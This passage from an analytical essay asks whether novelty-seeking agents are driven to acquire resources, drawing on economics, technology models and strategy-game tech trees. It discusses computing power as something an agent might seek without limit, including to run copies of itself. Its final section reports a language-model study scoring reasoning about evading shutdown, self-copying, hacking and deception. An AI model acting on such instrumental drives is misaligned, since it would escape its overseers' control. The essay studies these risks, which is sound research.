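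The laboratory agent has the best reason to acquire something, because waiting will not make the old microscope show finer detail. If the old microscope can distinguish 8 kinds of sample and the new one 1,024, the maximum entropy of the agent's observations rises from 3 bits to 10. But if the agent's software reduces every image to "crystals" or "no crystals", the maximum is one bit with either microscope.

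The agent could also try new mixtures with the equipment it already has. If its reward is prediction error, it might keep repeating an experiment with random results, much as the television with random channels slowed Burda and colleagues' agents in the maze.

The web crawler mainly needs time to reach new pages. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) describes web pages on related topics as conceptually adjacent. It models how one new thing leads to another and tests the model on Wikipedia edits, tags in annotation systems, words in texts and songs played from online catalogues. One song can lead a listener to another without the listener having to collect the first. Likewise, a crawler that reads one page per second can get through 86,400 pages a day without keeping any of them, although logins and paywalls will block it in places.

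The cupboard adds little to what the household robot can see in a flat full of movable things. If the robot can put ten different objects in any ten of twenty places, it has about 670 billion arrangements to try, which would take around 21,000 years at one per second. A robot whose representation distinguished all of these would have little need for the key. A robot that recorded only which room it was in would run out of new states within minutes, but opening the cupboard wouldn't give it another. The key matters most to a robot whose representation ignores rearranged cups but includes the contents of cupboards, and a robot won't necessarily have such a representation.

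The robot also needs electricity, which resembles the food that path-occupying agents looked for. This need gives it a reason to return to its charger but not to collect chargers.

### When a detour pays

A rough calculation combines the cost of a resource, the novelty available without it and the risk that it opens nothing. Suppose an agent earns n units of novelty per step where it is. Getting the resource takes c steps, during which it earns nothing. With probability p, the resource then opens states that bring m units per step. Otherwise, the agent goes back to earning n. If γ is the discount factor, the detour pays when

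m/n > 1 + (γ^(−c) − 1)/p.

The table shows how much richer in novelty the new states have to be if the agent discounts reward by 1% per step.

| Steps to get the resource | Required m/n if it certainly opens something | Required m/n if the chance is one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 500 | 152 | 1,513 |

A 100-step detour is worthwhile in a game whose items nearly always lead to a new area if that area is about three times as rich in novelty as the old one. In a world where only one resource in ten leads to a new area, the area has to be 18 times as rich. The calculation assumes that novelty doesn't fade. If it fades in the agent's present surroundings, n falls towards zero, and eventually even a long detour with a small chance of success becomes worthwhile.

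An agent that can easily test a resource faces less risk. Tarsney argues that free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always act as it would have without it. So an agent loses nothing by testing an unknown item if the test is free, and it may gain something. But it usually needs only one item for the test.

### Technologies made from earlier ones

Defenders of the broader claim can argue that technology has gates that no game designer put there. The biologist Stuart Kauffman describes how what already exists limits what can come next. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his book *Investigations*, which defines the adjacent possible as the molecules that don't yet exist but are "one reaction step away from the actual". Each new molecule makes further reactions possible, so the adjacent possible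 keeps expanding.

*The TAP equation* (2022) analyses a simple model of this theory of the adjacent possible, in which the objects may be anything from molecules to patents and songs. If there are M(t) objects at time t, the number at the next step is

M(t + 1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to M(t). C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of the existing objects, αᵢ is the share of these combinations that produce something new, and μ is the share of existing objects that disappear.

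For example, suppose objects combine only in pairs, and at each step 1% of pairs produce something new and 5% of objects disappear. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which produce 0.45 new objects on average while 0.5 disappear, so the collection slowly shrinks. A hundred objects form 4,950 pairs, which produce about 50 new objects while 5 disappear. A novelty-seeking agent would benefit from a large collection here, but M counts different objects, so a second copy of the same object adds nothing.

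*Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (2022) reports that its model accurately reproduces the "hockey stick" of economic growth, a long slow phase followed by an explosive one. This is fairly weak evidence for gates, since other self-reinforcing processes can produce the same curve.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares worlds in which novelties lead to one another with worlds in which they don't, using a model of repeated draws from an urn of coloured balls. In Hoppe's older version of the urn, new colours don't trigger others, and the number of colours grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. If new colours do trigger others, the number grows as a power of the number of draws. For example, one simple case of Hoppe's urn gives about 7 colours after 1,000 draws and 14 after a million, while square-root growth gives about 32 and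 1,000. An agent in a world where novelties trigger others would take much longer to run out of new things, provided that it could find the novelties that do so.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that economic growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn them into something usable. In this model, new ideas come from recombining old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to develop better varieties. The economist Charles Jones, building on this work, treats ideas as recipes and describes the number of possible recipes as essentially infinite. If a recipe can include or omit each of 100 ingredients, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ recipes, and testing a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. An explorer with this many recipes to test has little need for more ingredients, but could use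 more laboratories or computing power.

### Stepping stones in a simulation

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) simulated this kind of combination with logic circuits. The program usually started with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step, it randomly wired up to 12 existing circuits together. If the new circuit met a listed need better or more efficiently than existing circuits did, the program kept it as a component for later steps. Within 250,000 steps, the program produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two 4-bit numbers. With a shorter list of needs chosen to help with addition, it produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps.

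Complex circuits depended on simpler ones. When the researchers removed the full adder, which adds three single bits, from the shorter list, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The number of possible functions helps explain this. The full adder's three inputs and two outputs allow 65,536 functions, while the 2-bit adder's four inputs and three outputs allow about 281 trillion. A random search can find the full adder and build on it, but is very unlikely to find the 2-bit adder directly.

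The full adder wasn't a strict prerequisite for the 2-bit adder, however. When the full adder was on the list, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, because circuits that came close to a full adder were useful for both.

The simulation shows that complicated things can depend on simpler ones even if nobody has drawn a tech tree. But it still relied considerably on its designers, Arthur and Polak, who wrote the list of needs. When they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the program did less well. The list therefore works rather like the curriculum that Burda and colleagues credit to game designers.

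Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real needs don't come in a posted list, but argue that economic and technical signals usually make them clear. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation as a model of an economy. It doesn't apply to a reward-free agent, which has no customers and would have to keep a circuit because it was new, whether or not it was useful.

### Exports that lead to other exports

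Trade data suggest that whole countries also depend on what they can already do. Economists have mapped 775 classes of exported goods in a "product space", where two products are close if the same countries tend to specialize in both. A country specializes in a product if that product makes up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. The proximity of products i and j is

φ(i, j) = min[P(i | j), P(j | i)],

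where P(i | j) is the share of countries specializing in j that also specialize in i. If 20 countries specialize in apples, 10 in pears and 8 in both, the two shares are 0.4 and 0.8, so the proximity is 0.4.

Countries usually moved into products close to those they already exported. A country had almost no chance of specializing in a new product within five years if its closest existing speciality had a proximity of 0.1 to that product. At a proximity of 0.8, the chance was about 15%.

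Machinery, metal products and chemicals form a dense core, while fishing, farming and mining products are mostly in sparser regions. In a simulation where countries could repeatedly move to any product with a proximity above 0.6, Korea had spread through the core after four rounds, while Chile spread slowly. When the threshold was raised to 0.65, Chile couldn't spread at all.

The product space resembles a tech tree, but proximity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two products led to the other. Apples and pears are probably close because they need similar soil, climate, packing and refrigerated trucks, but a stock of apples doesn't help anyone grow pears. Similarly, a country can export a lot of ore and still be far from making machinery. These data therefore support the idea that skills and equipment open new possibilities much more than the idea that stockpiled goods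 do.

### Dead ends and the history in tech trees

Even if every technology depends on earlier ones, most may not lead to new ones. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, holds that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and that only a few become building blocks for others. The simulated circuits followed the same pattern: a few were used heavily and many were used little. When a better circuit replaced an old one, the old one's components sometimes lost their last use and disappeared as well. An agent that had stockpiled those components would have had no further use for them.

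*Technology Trees*, an article by Ghys in the journal *Game Studies*, compares four strategy games that represent the history of technology: *Age of Empires*, *Empire Earth*, *Rise of Nations* and *Civilization IV*. Ghys played them for 160 hours and interviewed their lead designers by e-mail. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of *Civilization IV*, said he pinned about 80 innovations to a cork board and connected them with rubber bands.

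Ghys finds it logical that the games leave out famous dead ends such as zeppelins, since technologies in a tree should lead somewhere. Rick Goodman, lead designer of *Empire Earth* and co-lead designer of *Age of Empires*, said that many of the most significant technologies didn't fit a function in the game. Anyone who learned about technology from such trees would overestimate p, the chance that a resource opens up new states.

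The trees also impose an order that history didn't always follow. In *Civilization IV*, a long chain of requirements makes mysticism necessary for robotics. A civilization in the game that has writing but no alphabet can never develop literature or drama, and Johnson concedes that China is a counterexample.

The games also differ in what their technologies lead to. Ghys found 35 technologies that appear in more than one game, but only five have similar effects. For example, the printing press leads to the Reformation in *Empire Earth* and to the scientific method in *Rise of Nations* and *Civilization IV*. Bruce Shelley, who worked on *Age of Empires*, recalled that the designers ended up choosing the effects the game needed and then giving them suitable names. We would expect more similarity if the games had all copied a single tree from history.

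Real technologies may still have prerequisites. Ghys criticizes the fixed sequence, and a technology can depend on earlier ones even when there is more than one way to reach it. *Civilization IV* allows this for some technologies, such as rocketry, which a player can reach through either flight or artillery. The more routes there are, the less an agent needs any particular resource.

Players can also find routes that the designers didn't intend. Competitive players of *Age of Empires* discovered that they could get food more efficiently from berries and hunting than from farms, and so reached the Bronze Age about a minute sooner. They still had to gather food, so bypassing a technology doesn't necessarily reduce the need for resources.

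*Playing Games with Technology*, which examines the *Civilization* series, warns that many players bring their own assumptions about the history of technology to the games and can therefore accept the games' premises uncritically. Readers of Crafter results could make a similar mistake. The game's progression from wood to stone to iron looks so natural that they may take an agent's progress through it as evidence of how the agent would behave elsewhere.

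### Keys, money and computing power

When a resource does open new states, it also matters whether more of it would open others. A second copy of a key is useless once the door is open, but more money can keep opening new states because it buys different things, such as a key today and a microscope tomorrow.

Let N(k) be the number of states an agent can reach with k units of a resource, treating states that differ only in how many units it holds as the same. One more unit raises the maximum state entropy by log₂[N(k + 1)/N(k)] bits. The table compares three kinds of resource for an agent that starts with 20 reachable states.

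| Unit | A key that opens 80 states | A resource that opens 80 more states per unit | A resource that doubles the states per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 3rd | 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 11th | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

An agent that has a key has no reason to collect a second one. If each unit of a resource opens a fixed number of states, the agent always gains something from another unit, but it will stop once the gain is no longer worth the effort. Only a resource that keeps multiplying the number of states the agent can reach gives it a constant reason to get more.

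Many useful things resemble keys. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* describes goods that act as catalysts, helping to make other goods without being consumed. One hammer can help build many tables. Knowledge is similar, since an agent learns nothing from a second copy of a recipe. Fuel has to be replaced, so the agent has a reason to keep gathering it, but only at about the rate the agent burns it.

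Money and computing power come closer to supporting open-ended accumulation. They can serve many purposes, and in Weitzman's model the capacity to process ideas is what limits growth. But their returns may diminish. If the number of new items grows with the square root of the number of draws, as in the urn example, doubling computing power yields only 41% more new items.

A novelty bonus such as RND's rewards each unfamiliar observation separately, so the logarithm in the table doesn't apply to it directly. Time still limits how many observations an agent can make, so money that makes a million more states available is of little use to an agent that lives for only 10,000 steps. Computing power could raise that limit by letting the agent take more steps or run several copies of itself. This makes it the clearest example of a resource that a novelty-seeking agent might want without a fixed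 upper limit, provided that the agent can discover this effect and has a way to obtain more computing power.

The game experiments provide almost no evidence about such resources. Crafter and the block world limit how much an agent can carry. Each key in Montezuma's Revenge opens another door, but the first level has only a few keys. A better test would let agents collect unlimited currency and spend it on access to newly generated regions. If they kept far more than they could spend in their remaining steps, access to new regions wouldn't explain the surplus.

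### A test on language models

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for instrumental convergence in a language model. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, they gave the same 76 written scenarios to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, and used another language model to judge whether the answers showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The rate was 25.0% after training on example answers, 38.2% after training on preferences, 46.1% early in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and 11.8% at the end. These rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with only 69% of the verdicts on average. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and three forms of deception, but none is specifically about gathering resources. More importantly, the model only had to write an answer, which gave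 it no access to new states, and its training rewarded correct answers instead of novelty. The test therefore has no gate that an experimenter could remove, and the changes in rate don't show whether exploration leads to acquisition.
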